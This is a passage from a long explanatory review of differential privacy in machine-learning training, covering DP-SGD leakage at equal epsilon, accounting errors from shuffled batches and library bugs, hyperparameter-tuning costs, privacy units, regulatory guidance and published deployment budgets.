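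A plausible reason is that the two runs spread the leakage differently over training. In the 150-step run, Jane's record enters only about three batches, each with fairly little noise. This usually gives an attacker weak evidence, but an unlucky draw of batches and noise can expose her badly. In the 2,000-step run, her record enters about 46 batches, each with more noise. Lucky and unlucky draws average out over that many batches, so extreme exposure is rarer, but the typical attacker learns more. Giving both runs the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ matches them on very rare outcomes but lets them differ on common ones.

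Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, had already measured the effect on reconstruction. They trained small models on 1,000 handwritten digits. The attacker knew 999 of them and had a shortlist of ten candidates for the last, so the baseline was 10%. The attacker also saw the noisy gradient from every step. The attack works like this:

1. At each step, subtract the gradients of the known digits from the noisy sum.
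2. Compute the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced, and measure how well it lines up with what remains.
3. Add up each candidate's scores over the steps. If a record enters only a fraction q of the batches, count only the highest fraction q of its scores.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest total.

Hayes and colleagues fixed ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps T = 100, and adjusted the noise σ as they changed the sampling rate q. At q = 0.01, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and no attack could exceed about 20%. At q = 0.99, it succeeded about 32% of the time, and the limit was about 35%. The limit is 1 − f(0.1), where f is the trade-off curve, so it rose entirely because the curve changed shape. The limit also generally rose with more steps.

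The clipping norm can also matter, because ε is calculated as if every gradient had the maximum length. With a clipping norm of 0.1, all the gradients reached that length, and the attack nearly matched the limit. With a norm of 1, many were shorter, and the attack did worse at the same ε. Hayes and colleagues think these records are actually better protected than the guarantee states.

*Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Δ-divergence to measure the most privacy a developer could lose by choosing one run over another with the same ε. It is the largest increase in an attacker's accuracy, over all possible prior odds, from attacking one run instead of the other. Equivalently, it is the smallest distance by which the safer run's trade-off curve must move, both left and down, to lie on or below the riskier run's curve everywhere.

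They compared a run with q = 0.01, T = 500 and σ = 0.54 with runs that had higher q, more steps and more noise. All the runs satisfied ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The largest Δ was about 0.12, so some attacker would be right 12 percentage points more often. Δ grew with both q and T, but was more sensitive to q. In the settings that Hayes and colleagues had studied, a Δ of 0.12 corresponded to a rise of about 15 percentage points in the upper limit on reconstruction success.

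More noise per step can therefore accompany more leakage when the developer uses the extra noise to train for more steps at the same ε. Kaissis and colleagues reanalysed seven published settings for an image classifier, all at ε = 8, in which σ and the number of steps varied together. Accuracy was highest at σ = 3, but the excess risk compared with the σ = 2 run kept growing as σ rose, so settings above σ = 3 were worse than σ = 3 for both accuracy and privacy. Kaissis and colleagues warn that the large batches and long training now recommended for private models fall in the most vulnerable range.

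Which of two runs is safer can also depend on the attacker. In one comparison, the run with slightly higher worst-case risk was safer against an attacker who was already nearly sure whether the record was in the data. Publishing the whole trade-off curve would reveal such differences. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) proposes a shorter alternative, reporting a limit on Δ along with ε and δ.

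Crossing profiles explain why batch size and steps matter at a fixed ε, but not why the learning rate does, since it does not affect the profile. Their effect also seems too small to account for all of the spread in Hu and colleagues' results. A complete explanation may take a while. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) says that developing a rigorous theory of how DP-SGD influences memorisation is an open challenge.

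### What a leakage test can certify

Suppose a regulator tests a model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4 and finds that it leaks an acceptable amount. Hu and colleagues point out that the regulator cannot then safely approve all DP-SGD models with ε of 4 or less. A model with ε = 3 could memorise more than the tested model if it was trained with a higher learning rate or for longer. Approving everything at or below the tested ε would be sound for a single release with Gaussian noise.

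The regulator could test many combinations of settings and base the limit on the leakiest, which would be expensive. It could also rely on a mathematical bound. Bounds on membership inference and reconstruction hold for every model with a given guarantee, whatever its training settings, but no such bound is generally available for measures like the compression score.

Developers therefore need to test each model before releasing it. Google found no memorised passages when it tested *VaultGemma* at ε ≤ 2, but another model with ε = 2 could still have memorised some. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends testing synthetic data for leaks before using or sharing it, even when it has a formal guarantee.

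### Does memorisation measure what differential privacy limits?

Hu and colleagues' guarantee covers one email or one profile entry at a time, but their secrets appear in several, so a model can reveal them without violating the guarantee. Even after they removed duplicate emails, the most common secret, a lawyer's contact details, appears in 925 emails, and the rarest in 24. Even at ε = 1, ignoring δ, the guarantee allows 24 emails together to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e²⁴, or about 26 billion. An author's genre appears in 3.65 entries on average, and in about four times as many once the paraphrases are included.

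They reply that the privacy unit matters less in their study because they compare models with one another rather than asking whether a given ε protects enough. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, since every model at a given ε had the same data and the same formal guarantee. The privacy unit still makes the spread less surprising, because the guarantee places almost no limit on how much a model may reveal about a fact that many records share.

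Their results average over secrets, while differential privacy bounds the worst case. But the settings had the same effects when they used the most memorised secret instead, and the correlation with the audited ε was −0.29. They conclude that the mismatch is between what differential privacy guarantees, which they describe as preventing re-identification, and what memorisation tests measure.

Hayes and colleagues tested something closer to what the guarantee covers, because their attacker targets a single record. Changing the sampling rate while keeping ε at 4 roughly doubled the attack's success, but that success never exceeded the mathematical limit.

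## Can the stated ε be wrong, or protect less than it seems to?

Every limit computed from ε holds only if the stated ε is correct. The stated value can be too low if developers calculate ε for one sampling method but train with another, if their code has bugs, or if they leave some training runs out of the calculation. Even a correct ε may cover only one of a person's records, or only part of the data behind the model.

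### Shuffled batches

A privacy accountant for DP-SGD usually assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently with probability q. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, splits it into batches of equal size and trains on each in turn. Poisson sampling is slow when the data do not fit in memory, because it needs random access to the whole dataset. Its batches also vary in size, and some hardware, such as Google's TPUs, requires fixed sizes.

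An example in the first shuffled batch cannot also be in the second, so the batches depend on one another and their privacy loss is hard to calculate. Many developers therefore shuffle but report the ε for Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this ε can differ substantially from the one for shuffling.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the difference between shuffling and Poisson sampling with a simplified version of DP-SGD. Suppose Jane Smith's record contributes +1 to a sum and every other record contributes −1. With shuffled batches of B records, every batch adds up to −B except Jane's, which adds up to −B + 2, or to −B + 1 if her record is blanked out. The attacker sees these sums with noise added and looks for the odd one. Under Poisson sampling, the odd sum is harder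 to spot because batch sizes vary, and Jane's record is left out of about 37% of passes through the data. For one pass of 100 batches with σ = 1, the Poisson accountant gives ε = 0.73, but the audited ε with shuffling was 4.01.

They then audited 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. One paper states that its models used shuffling, and the other's code shuffles by default. They found a substantial gap in two-thirds of the combinations. The table gives the largest gap for four of the datasets.

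| Dataset | Stated ε | Audited ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photos of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The attacker in these audits controls every gradient, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues also trained real classifiers on photos of clothing at a stated ε of 1. An attacker who could insert Jane's gradient and one other per batch reached an audited ε of 3.46 with batches of 100, but 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An attacker who could insert only Jane's gradient stayed below the stated ε in every setting. Shuffling may therefore make little difference to realistic attacks, but the Poisson ε is still not a valid guarantee for a shuffled model.

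Training leaks more when the data are not fully shuffled. At a stated ε of 0.1, the audited ε was 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 when the program shuffled only within blocks of 1,000 records, and 1.00 when it formed batches first and then shuffled their order. Annamalai and colleagues found the last method in 290 public code files, compared with about 10,800 that shuffled first, though mostly in projects that make no privacy claims. Drawing a new random batch of fixed size at each step is also not a safe substitute for Poisson sampling. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) gives realistic settings in which ε is about 1 with Poisson sampling and above 10 with fixed-size batches.

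Shuffling is faster, and many large-scale projects still prefer it for that reason, according to Modi and colleagues. But Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, made Poisson sampling practical on large datasets. They set a maximum batch size well above the expected one, randomly drop examples from the rare batch that exceeds it, and fill smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples. A small correction to the accounting covers the dropped examples. At the same σ, the resulting models performed about as well as those trained with shuffling, so developers lose little by making the sampling match the accounting.

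### Dividing by a private number

Each step of DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size, qN. Privacy accounting usually ignores this division. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that the division can leak information, because N is larger by one when Jane's record is in the data.

The leak is easiest to see when all the gradients are zero, so that the update consists only of noise. Each coordinate of the update then has a standard deviation of σC/(qN) without Jane's record and a slightly smaller one, σC/(q(N + 1)), with it. An attacker can estimate the standard deviation from the n coordinates with a relative error of about 1/√(2n), so a model with more parameters gives a better estimate. Raising σ does not reduce the leak, because it increases both standard deviations by the same factor.

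Wang and colleagues audited four published implementations of DP-SGD, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. However, they audited a single training step on four or five images, with σ = 10. Adding the fifth image shrinks the noise by 20%, and the models had more than 20,000 parameters, enough to measure the noise to within 0.5%. With 60,000 records, an extra record would shrink the noise by only 0.0017%, and an attacker would need to combine about 1,200 steps to measure that difference in a model with 1.5 million parameters.

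The effect can be larger in recent versions of Opacus, Meta's software library for private training, which round qN down to a whole number. An extra record usually doesn't change the rounded number, but at q = 0.005, the 140,200th record raises it from 700 to 701, which shrinks the noise by 0.14%. If the gradients are zero, someone could detect this change from a single step of training a model with 1.5 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also calculate weaker guarantees for 200 steps in this case, but acknowledge that a flaw in the one-step analysis does not by itself prove that the stated ε for a whole training run is too low.

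This leak disappears if the divisor is a fixed public constant. Dividing by 512 regardless of the data, for example, uses only the noisy sum, so it is post-processing and the standard guarantee holds. Wang and colleagues' proof also gives the standard result when the rounded divisor is the same for both datasets. Their argument is a valid criticism of code that computes the divisor from private data, but it does not show that DP-SGD itself is unsound. The dataset's size, N, also causes no problem if neighbouring datasets differ by swapping one record for another, since N is then the same for both.

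### Bugs in privacy libraries

The same Opacus problem appears in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026), a broader audit of 12 open-source libraries that found 13 privacy violations. The audit tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but forces those steps to return the recorded outputs. Any difference elsewhere in the program must come from private data that bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the program assumes.

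Several of the bugs were simple mistakes:

- SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values in a dataset but then calculated a statistic from the original, unlimited data.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression set the noise from a variable's lower bound and ignored its upper bound, so the noise could be far too small.
- Synthcity's PrivBayes, which generates synthetic data, could set the noise to zero under some settings.
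- MOSTLY AI's data generator could spend ε twice on the same column but count it once.

Most of the bugs were in tools for statistics or synthetic data. The audit found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, two other libraries for DP-SGD, but that result applies only to the datasets and parts of the code it tested. For Opacus, Cebere and colleagues recommend asking users to state the dataset's size as a public number, or spending some of the privacy budget to estimate it.

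### The cost of tuning

Developers often train a model many times on the private data with different settings and release the best version. Each run may satisfy the stated ε, but the choice of which version to release also depends on the data. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) says that developers still commonly tune exhaustively and count the privacy loss of only one run. Hu and colleagues state that they did this.

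Randomised response shows how choosing the best of several runs can increase ε. Suppose each run outputs "in" with probability 3/4 if Jane's record is in the data and 1/4 if it is not, and otherwise outputs "out", so one run has ε = ln 3. The developer does ten runs and releases "in" if any run outputs it, because "in" gets a better score. The developer therefore releases "out" only if all ten runs output it, which has a probability of (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%, without Jane's record and (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, with it. The ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the released result has ten times the ε of a single run.

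Choosing the number of runs at random greatly reduces this privacy loss. If the developer stops after each run with probability 10%, there are still ten runs on average, but an "out" may mean that only one run took place. The probability of releasing "out" is now 23.1% without Jane's record and 3.2% with it, a ratio of about 7. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that this kind of selection can satisfy 3ε when each run satisfies ε with δ = 0, as *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) describes. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021), Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke reduced the total to 2ε by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution.

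Papernot and Steinke also extended the analysis to Rényi differential privacy, a form of accounting better suited to Gaussian noise. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that if the number of runs follows a Poisson distribution, the privacy loss grows only with the logarithm of the average number of runs. These results cover random search, where earlier runs do not influence which settings the developer tries next. Many automated tuners do choose settings based on earlier runs, and Ponomareva and colleagues describe private tuning as "in its infancy".

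*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* gives an example whose privacy loss almost reaches the general bound, so no bound that holds for every tuning procedure can be much lower. The example was built to show this, and ordinary tuning may leak much less. Leaving out the privacy loss from tuning is defensible in a study like Hu and colleagues', which compares models with one another. It is harder to defend when a hospital releases a model with a stated ε, because patients' records also influenced the choice of settings.

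### One person with many records

Suppose a hospital has calculated ε correctly and its model satisfies ε = 1 for each record. If Jane has 20 records, removing them all takes 20 steps between neighbouring datasets. Each step can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e, so together they can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million.

The δ terms also build up. For k records, the combined allowance is

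δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

With k = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this comes to about 2,800. A probability allowance above 1 permits anything, so this calculation gives Jane no guarantee.

The full trade-off curve gives a more useful answer. For Gaussian noise, ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 0.27, and the guarantee for k records is kμ. The last column of the table shows how often an attacker starting from even odds could correctly guess whether all or none of Jane's records were used.

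| Jane's records | Largest change in probability, ignoring δ | Highest accuracy under Gaussian DP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 55% |
| 5 | 148 times | 75% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 91% |
| 20 | 485 million times | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and 20 records may reveal less in practice. But a developer who wants to promise people protection has to make the person the privacy unit, which means limiting the combined influence of everything each person contributed. This usually requires more noise or less data per person. Protecting single records is simpler and is enough when each person has only one record.

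Repeated collection has a similar effect. Cyffers recalls that Apple's first system for collecting data with differential privacy allowed ε = 16 per person per day. Simple addition gives a total of ε = 112 after a week.

### Secrets in other people's records

Even a guarantee that covers everything Jane contributed does not cover what other people wrote about her. Her phone number may appear in emails from 50 colleagues, and removing her own emails leaves those copies in place. Deleting exact duplicates helps only partly, because the same fact can appear in different words. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, giving some fictional authors more of the paraphrased repeats than others increased average memorisation, even though the total amount of data stayed the same.

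Other people's records can also reveal Jane's secret without mentioning her, as when an infection spreads through her household. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, point out that deleting her record then does not create a risk-free dataset for comparison. In the extreme case where one person could have affected every record, the only risk-free dataset would be empty, and a model that had to look almost the same as one trained on no data would be useless.

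Pufferfish privacy is an alternative for correlated data. The developer lists plausible ways the records could be related, and the guarantee limits what an attacker who assumes any of these relationships can learn about a person. But guarantees for separate releases do not always combine. Bai and colleagues construct procedures that leak nothing when run once but can reveal the entire dataset when run twice, and they prove that preventing this requires conditions much like those of differential privacy. They therefore suggest using existing differentially private methods and adjusting ε for how strongly the records influence one another.

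Differential privacy is not designed to hide what other people's data reveal about Jane, since her relatives' records would point to her infection even if the hospital never used hers. Protecting a secret that a family shares requires a guarantee that covers all of the family's records together.

### Public data outside the guarantee

Developers first train many private models on public data without privacy noise, then fine-tune them on private data with DP-SGD. The stated ε covers only the fine-tuning. If Jane's address was on a web page in the public data, the finished model could reproduce it word for word without violating the guarantee.

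In *Position* (2022), Florian Tramèr and colleagues question whether developers should treat large collections of web text and images as public in this sense. People may have posted their information for another purpose, or someone else may have posted it without their consent. Tramèr and colleagues warn that calling the resulting models "private" could damage trust in differential privacy. They also point out that the largest models benefit most from this approach but are too big for people to run on their own devices, so users may have to send private data to a company to use them.

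Cyffers adds that the public and private datasets in experiments often overlap. If a private record also appears in the public data, a guarantee for the whole process has to cover both copies.

The argument for fine-tuning a public model with differential privacy is that it protects the most sensitive data while using information that is already available. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that several language models lost only a little performance when developers fine-tuned them this way. A hospital that adapts a public model to its patients' notes can give those patients a real guarantee, as long as the notes were not in the public data. But the stated ε covers only the fine-tuning data, so it would be misleading to apply it to the whole model. Google avoided this problem by training VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start.

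### Guarantees that protect only labels, or rely on a trusted server

Label differential privacy protects only the label, which is the answer a model learns to predict. In advertising, the label might be whether Jane clicked on an advert, and the other data might be her age and browsing history. Neighbouring datasets differ only in one person's label, so a model could reveal everything else about her and still satisfy the guarantee. A small ε for labels is not comparable with the same ε for whole records. Label privacy makes sense if the attacker already knows the other data, as an advertising company might. Cyffers objects that if a model predicts the label accurately, the other data must reveal a lot about it, so treating them as harmless is hard to justify.

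A stated ε can also depend on whom people have to trust. In federated learning, a server usually combines the participants' updates. Suppose each of n devices adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s before sending its update. The noise in the total then has standard deviation s√n, so the ε against someone who sees only the total (the central ε) is roughly √n times smaller than the ε against someone who sees each device's message (the local ε). With 10,000 devices, the same noise gives a local ε of 10, which protects people even from the server, and a central ε of about 0.1.

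Cyffers warns against dismissing a system because its local ε is larger than another system's central ε. A trusted server has advantages, since it can remove outliers or measure more precisely how much noise the data need. The central ε is the right measure for an attacker who sees only the finished model, but it does not limit what Jane's updates reveal to the company that runs the server, or to anyone who breaks into it and reads them.

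## How do organisations decide what ε is acceptable?

Once a developer has calculated ε correctly and stated what it covers, someone still has to decide whether it is small enough. Most advice uses a threshold of either 1 or 10, and the evidence for the two differs.

### From 1 to 10

*Centering Policy and Practice* (Cummings and Sarathy, 2024) reports that privacy theorists used to recommend an ε between 0.01 and 1. The mathematical argument for this range is that ε = 1 limits any attacker who starts from even odds to 73% accuracy. But the cut-off is a judgement, because nothing in the mathematics changes at 1. The coin-flip survey about drug use has an ε of 1.1, just outside the range.

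Values this small often make large machine-learning models much less accurate. In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues therefore set out three tiers and advised developers to choose the lowest one they can:

| Tier | ε | Protection, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1 | Strong |
| 2 | Up to 10 | Reasonable for many applications |
| 3 | Above 10 | Weak or none from the guarantee alone, so developers may need other evidence, such as audits, before a release |

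They describe the limit of 10 as an "undocumented but still widely used goal". They endorse it mainly because complex models can keep acceptable accuracy at around that value. They concede that such a guarantee might look dubious, but point to attacks that do badly at much larger values. In one experiment on large language models, training with ε = 320 made an attack that extracts training text 15 times less successful. They also expect better accounting to show that the true ε is lower, especially for attackers who see only the final model.

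The attack evidence is relevant to reconstruction but is little help in judging membership inference, where strong attackers have come close to the limit set by the guarantee. The prediction about accounting has only partly come true, because such proofs mostly cover convex models, not neural networks.

The tiers also apply only to guarantees that cover everything a user contributed, or to data in which each user has only one example. Most of the published accuracy results that Ponomareva and colleagues cite are for example-level guarantees, which protect only single examples. If users have many examples each, a developer cannot use the guide to justify an example-level ε of 10.

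The rule that δ should be far below 1/n is based on a worst case, not on experiments, and developers don't always follow it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for NIST, recommends a δ of 10⁻⁵ in most cases when converting a guarantee from Gaussian DP or a similar format. With a million records, that is ten times 1/n. The exception is defensible because Gaussian noise does not cause the sudden, complete exposure that the rule is meant to prevent. Google's δ for VaultGemma, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, is also slightly above 1/n if the training data contained about 12.7 billion sequences.

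### What official guidance says

Near and Darais report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong privacy in most real situations, but they are less sure about larger values. Many organisations have used an ε between 1 and 20, and experiments show that values near the top of this range do not always protect people, although they may in some settings. Their draft lists how to set ε as an open question.

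Near and Darais consider the privacy unit more important than ε in many ways. In their example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in October. If the privacy unit is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less. But an attacker who knows everyone else's purchases might still work out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

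Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version of NIST SP 800-226 in March 2025. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the company Captain Compliance, they still treat the choice of ε as an open question. They also warn that values above about 10 may not protect people, especially those with unusual records, and encourage organisations to publish the values they choose.

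Data protection authorities first consider whether anyone could identify a person. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *About this guidance* (2025), tells organisations to reduce the risk of identification until it is "sufficiently remote". Its page on *Differential privacy* describes ε as a worst-case measure of information.

Under EU law, data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. As the commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* points out, the draft does not explain when to use differential privacy or any other particular technique. Organisations therefore have to choose ε themselves.

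These legal tests are hard to translate into an ε because they concern how likely it is that someone will identify a person, while ε limits how much one person's data can change that likelihood. Cummings and Sarathy describe the same mismatch between absolute and relative risk. They add that the law often treats privacy as binary, while differential privacy measures it on a continuous scale. To show that a risk is "sufficiently remote", an organisation also needs to estimate what attackers already know.

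### What organisations have chosen

Ponomareva and colleagues collected the first four values in this table. The census value is the published total for the redistricting data.

| Deployment | Privacy unit | Stated ε | Period or data covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, data from phones and computers | One user's data for one day | 2 to 16 | One day |
| Facebook, changes in how far users travel | One user's data for one day | 2 | One day |
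| Microsoft, machine learning | Everything a user contributed in six months | 4 | Six months |
| Google keyboard, next-word prediction in Spanish | All the examples on one device | 8.9 | One model |
| 2020 US census | One person, with a separate ε for housing units | 19.61 | One set of tables |
| VaultGemma | A sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2.0 | One model |

Microsoft's figure comes from a general description that does not name a product. As of 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues knew of only one launched model that was trained on private data and had a published privacy guarantee, which was the one in Google's keyboard.

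They do not report why the companies chose these values. The reasoning behind the census value is better known. Damien Desfontaines explains in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that the Census Bureau attacked its own data and used the results to decide to use differential privacy and to set its parameters. LinkedIn also reports using an attack to set the parameters for one of its analytics products.

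The Census Bureau also had to divide a fixed privacy budget among different statistics, so making one more accurate left less for the others. Cummings and Sarathy note that being open about this trade-off made some discussions harder, including those about how much to allocate to data about tribal communities.

### Why these values cannot be ranked

Facebook and VaultGemma both have an ε of 2, but Facebook's applies to one day of a user's data and VaultGemma's to one sequence of training text. By simple addition, a Facebook user with 30 days of data has a total ε of 60, as does someone whose writing fills 30 VaultGemma sequences, ignoring δ. The Google keyboard's ε of 8.9 covers everything on a device, however much its owner types. Five VaultGemma sequences add up to 10, so the keyboard's guarantee is stronger by this measure for anyone with at least that many. These totals are upper limits,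 and more careful accounting would usually lower them.

The period matters just as much for Apple. According to Cyffers, Apple advertised a budget of 1, while the system allowed 16 per day. Apple's devices add noise before they send the data, so the guarantee also limits what Apple itself can learn, whereas the census guarantee protects people only from those outside the Census Bureau, which holds the original answers.

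Differences in δ also change the numbers. Google derived the keyboard's 8.9 from a guarantee in another format, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which has a single parameter, ρ. A simple formula for converting it is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

The keyboard model has ρ = 0.81, which gives an ε of 6.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 9.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Google later launched about 20 more keyboard models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, or an ε of roughly 3 to 12 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula used to convert ρ to ε slightly overstates ε. When Desfontaines switched to a tighter one, several ε values in his public list of deployments fell, although the deployments had not changed.

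### How people understand ε

Choosing ε involves balancing privacy against accuracy, but Cummings and Sarathy list other considerations, such as the needs of vulnerable groups, ethical views about privacy and how the system may grow. They find that practitioners have very little guidance on turning these into a value for ε. Organisations may also have to divide the privacy budget among several teams or outside researchers. Cummings and Sarathy cite a study of people who manage sensitive datasets, which found that such decisions are extremely difficult.

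The people whose data are at stake have even less information to guide them. Cummings and Sarathy describe research in which the usual explanations of differential privacy did not help people make informed decisions about sharing their data. The researchers suggested using short labels, like those on food, or training people to understand the explanations, though another study found such training difficult.

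Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023) tested ways of explaining ε in a survey of 963 people. Explanations that stated the odds worked better than examples of noisy results, and better than standard descriptions that leave out ε. People were also less willing to share their data when ε was larger. This suggests that people can take ε into account if someone explains it in plain terms, although their survey answers may differ from what they would do.

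Cyffers suggests that such translations could work because people judging probabilities often respond to how much a piece of information changes the likelihood of something, rather than to the likelihood itself. Because ε also measures a change, it may fit people's intuitions better than other measures of risk. This is a conjecture, and Cyffers knows of no study that has tested it. She also argues that users should not have to interpret ε directly. Most people could not say how accurate a medical classifier needs to be, for example, but experts can work this out for a particular use.

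### A public register

In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed practitioners about how they used differential privacy, then proposed a public "Epsilon Registry". According to Cummings and Sarathy, organisations would report ε along with what the guarantee protects, how quickly they use up the privacy budget, how much privacy loss they allow before they retire the data, and why they made these choices.

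Desfontaines began his list in 2021. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) calls it a trusted resource but notes that it depends on one person and leaves out details that readers need to understand a deployment. The start-up Oblivious built a first version of a fuller register in 2024. Nanayakkara and colleagues then designed a more detailed format and filled it with 21 deployments (OpenDP, *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*). OpenDP, an open-source project led from Harvard, announced the live register in September 2025, and it had more than 30 entries by that December (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*).

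NIST has proposed to host the register. It published a draft plan in September 2025 and took comments until 5 December (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025). The group was still revising the plan in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources* (2026).

Altman and colleagues hope that a register will help regulators compare deployments and encourage organisations to offer stronger protection, but they observe that the few published ε values are already becoming "de facto benchmarks" for engineers. This makes some conventional advice circular, because Ponomareva and colleagues based their tiers partly on existing deployments, and later developers can now cite those tiers. If organisations publish large values without giving their reasons, a register could make those values look normal.

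A register also depends on organisations reporting their values honestly, and outsiders can rarely check from one or a few releases that the software added the right noise. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes a federated learning system, announced in October 2026, with guarantees that outsiders can verify. Such a system could let outsiders confirm that a stated ε is correct, but people would still have to decide whether that ε is acceptable.

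### Does a large ε make the guarantee meaningless?

According to Ponomareva and colleagues, Alberto Blanco-Justicia, Josep Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) describe guarantees with a large ε as "DP in the name only". In some of their experiments, ordinary ways of reducing overfitting protected models about as well as differential privacy with a large ε. One of these was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and avoids the extra computation that private training requires.

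Their criticism is strongest for membership inference, where ε = 10 by itself rules out almost nothing, and weaker for secrets that are hard to guess. The experiments show only that dropout resisted particular attacks. Unlike differential privacy, dropout sets no upper limit on what a better attack could achieve.

Desfontaines defends some large values with an imaginary hospital that wants to publish a model for predicting the length of patients' stays. The model needs ε = 42 to be useful. He suggests four steps:

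1. Improve the accounting. This might show that the same training run satisfies ε = 21.
2. Calculate the guarantee for smaller units. Each visit might have an ε of 7 and each diagnosis an ε of 2. If 75% of patients have only one visit, their own ε is 7.
3. Ask experts to attack the model.
4. Compare the model with what the hospital would otherwise release, and make a judgement.

The second step gives the hospital useful information, but it doesn't reduce the risk to patients with many visits, who may also be the sickest. Even an ε of 7 gives weak protection against some attackers. By Desfontaines's own calculation, an attacker's confidence could rise from 10% to more than 99%.

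His main argument is that organisations that reject a large ε rarely keep the data to themselves. They usually fall back on informal methods such as k-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as at least k − 1 others. He considers this strictly worse, because a large ε is still better than the infinite ε of these methods. Differential privacy with a large ε has also held up well against practical attacks, while researchers keep breaking the informal methods. If someone does find a successful attack, the organisation can lower ε until the guarantee becomes meaningful again. With k-anonymity, raising k from 20 to 30 may not help against an attack that compares several releases.

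This is a good argument for choosing differential privacy over k-anonymity, but a hospital may have other options, such as keeping the model private or allowing only approved researchers to use it. Either might be safer than publishing the model with ε = 21. Lowering ε after a successful attack protects only future releases, because the hospital cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

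### Is the difficulty of choosing ε a flaw?

Researchers often present the choice of ε as a weakness of differential privacy. *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023), for example, describes it as challenging because the consequences for privacy are hard to interpret. Cyffers argues that every method has this difficulty, but that it is hidden in most of them. Latanya Sweeney showed that the seemingly simple step of removing names can leave people identifiable, since postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. An attacker can also identify someone by combining two k-anonymous releases of the same data.

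These examples support Cyffers's point about the alternatives. But part of the difficulty comes from how developers report differential privacy, and they could remove that part by publishing the whole trade-off curve instead of one (ε, δ) pair. Estimating what an attacker already knows would still be hard under any method.

Cyffers also argues that complaints about ε push organisations towards unsafe methods that seem easier to explain. She gives the example of InstaHide, a method for disguising training images, whose developers continued to promote its privacy after researchers showed that they could fully reconstruct the data. The example does not show that anyone chose InstaHide because of doubts about ε, and Cyffers does not measure how often that happens. Her claim is still plausible, since Desfontaines also describes organisations falling back on informal methods.

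Her practical advice is closer to the critics' position than the dispute suggests. If ε remains large after careful accounting, she would let an organisation use the method in the hope that later analysis will give a lower value, but she would not let it claim full privacy. She also thinks some tasks are incompatible with privacy at any ε, such as predicting whether a particular person will click on an advert when that click is the information to be protected.

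## How do practitioners recover accuracy once ε is fixed?

After choosing ε and δ, a developer still has to choose the batch size, the number of steps, the clipping norm C and the learning rate. At the same ε, these settings can decide whether a model is useful, though some that raise accuracy also raise memorisation. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this order of work:

1. Choose the largest batch size and the most passes through the data that the computing budget allows.
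2. Train without noise at several clipping norms, and pick the smallest one that costs only a little accuracy.
3. Use the accountant to find the σ that gives the chosen ε.
4. Train with that σ at several learning rates and, if there is computing power to spare, at several clipping norms near the first choice.

The developer then keeps the most accurate model, usually without counting the privacy cost of the search.

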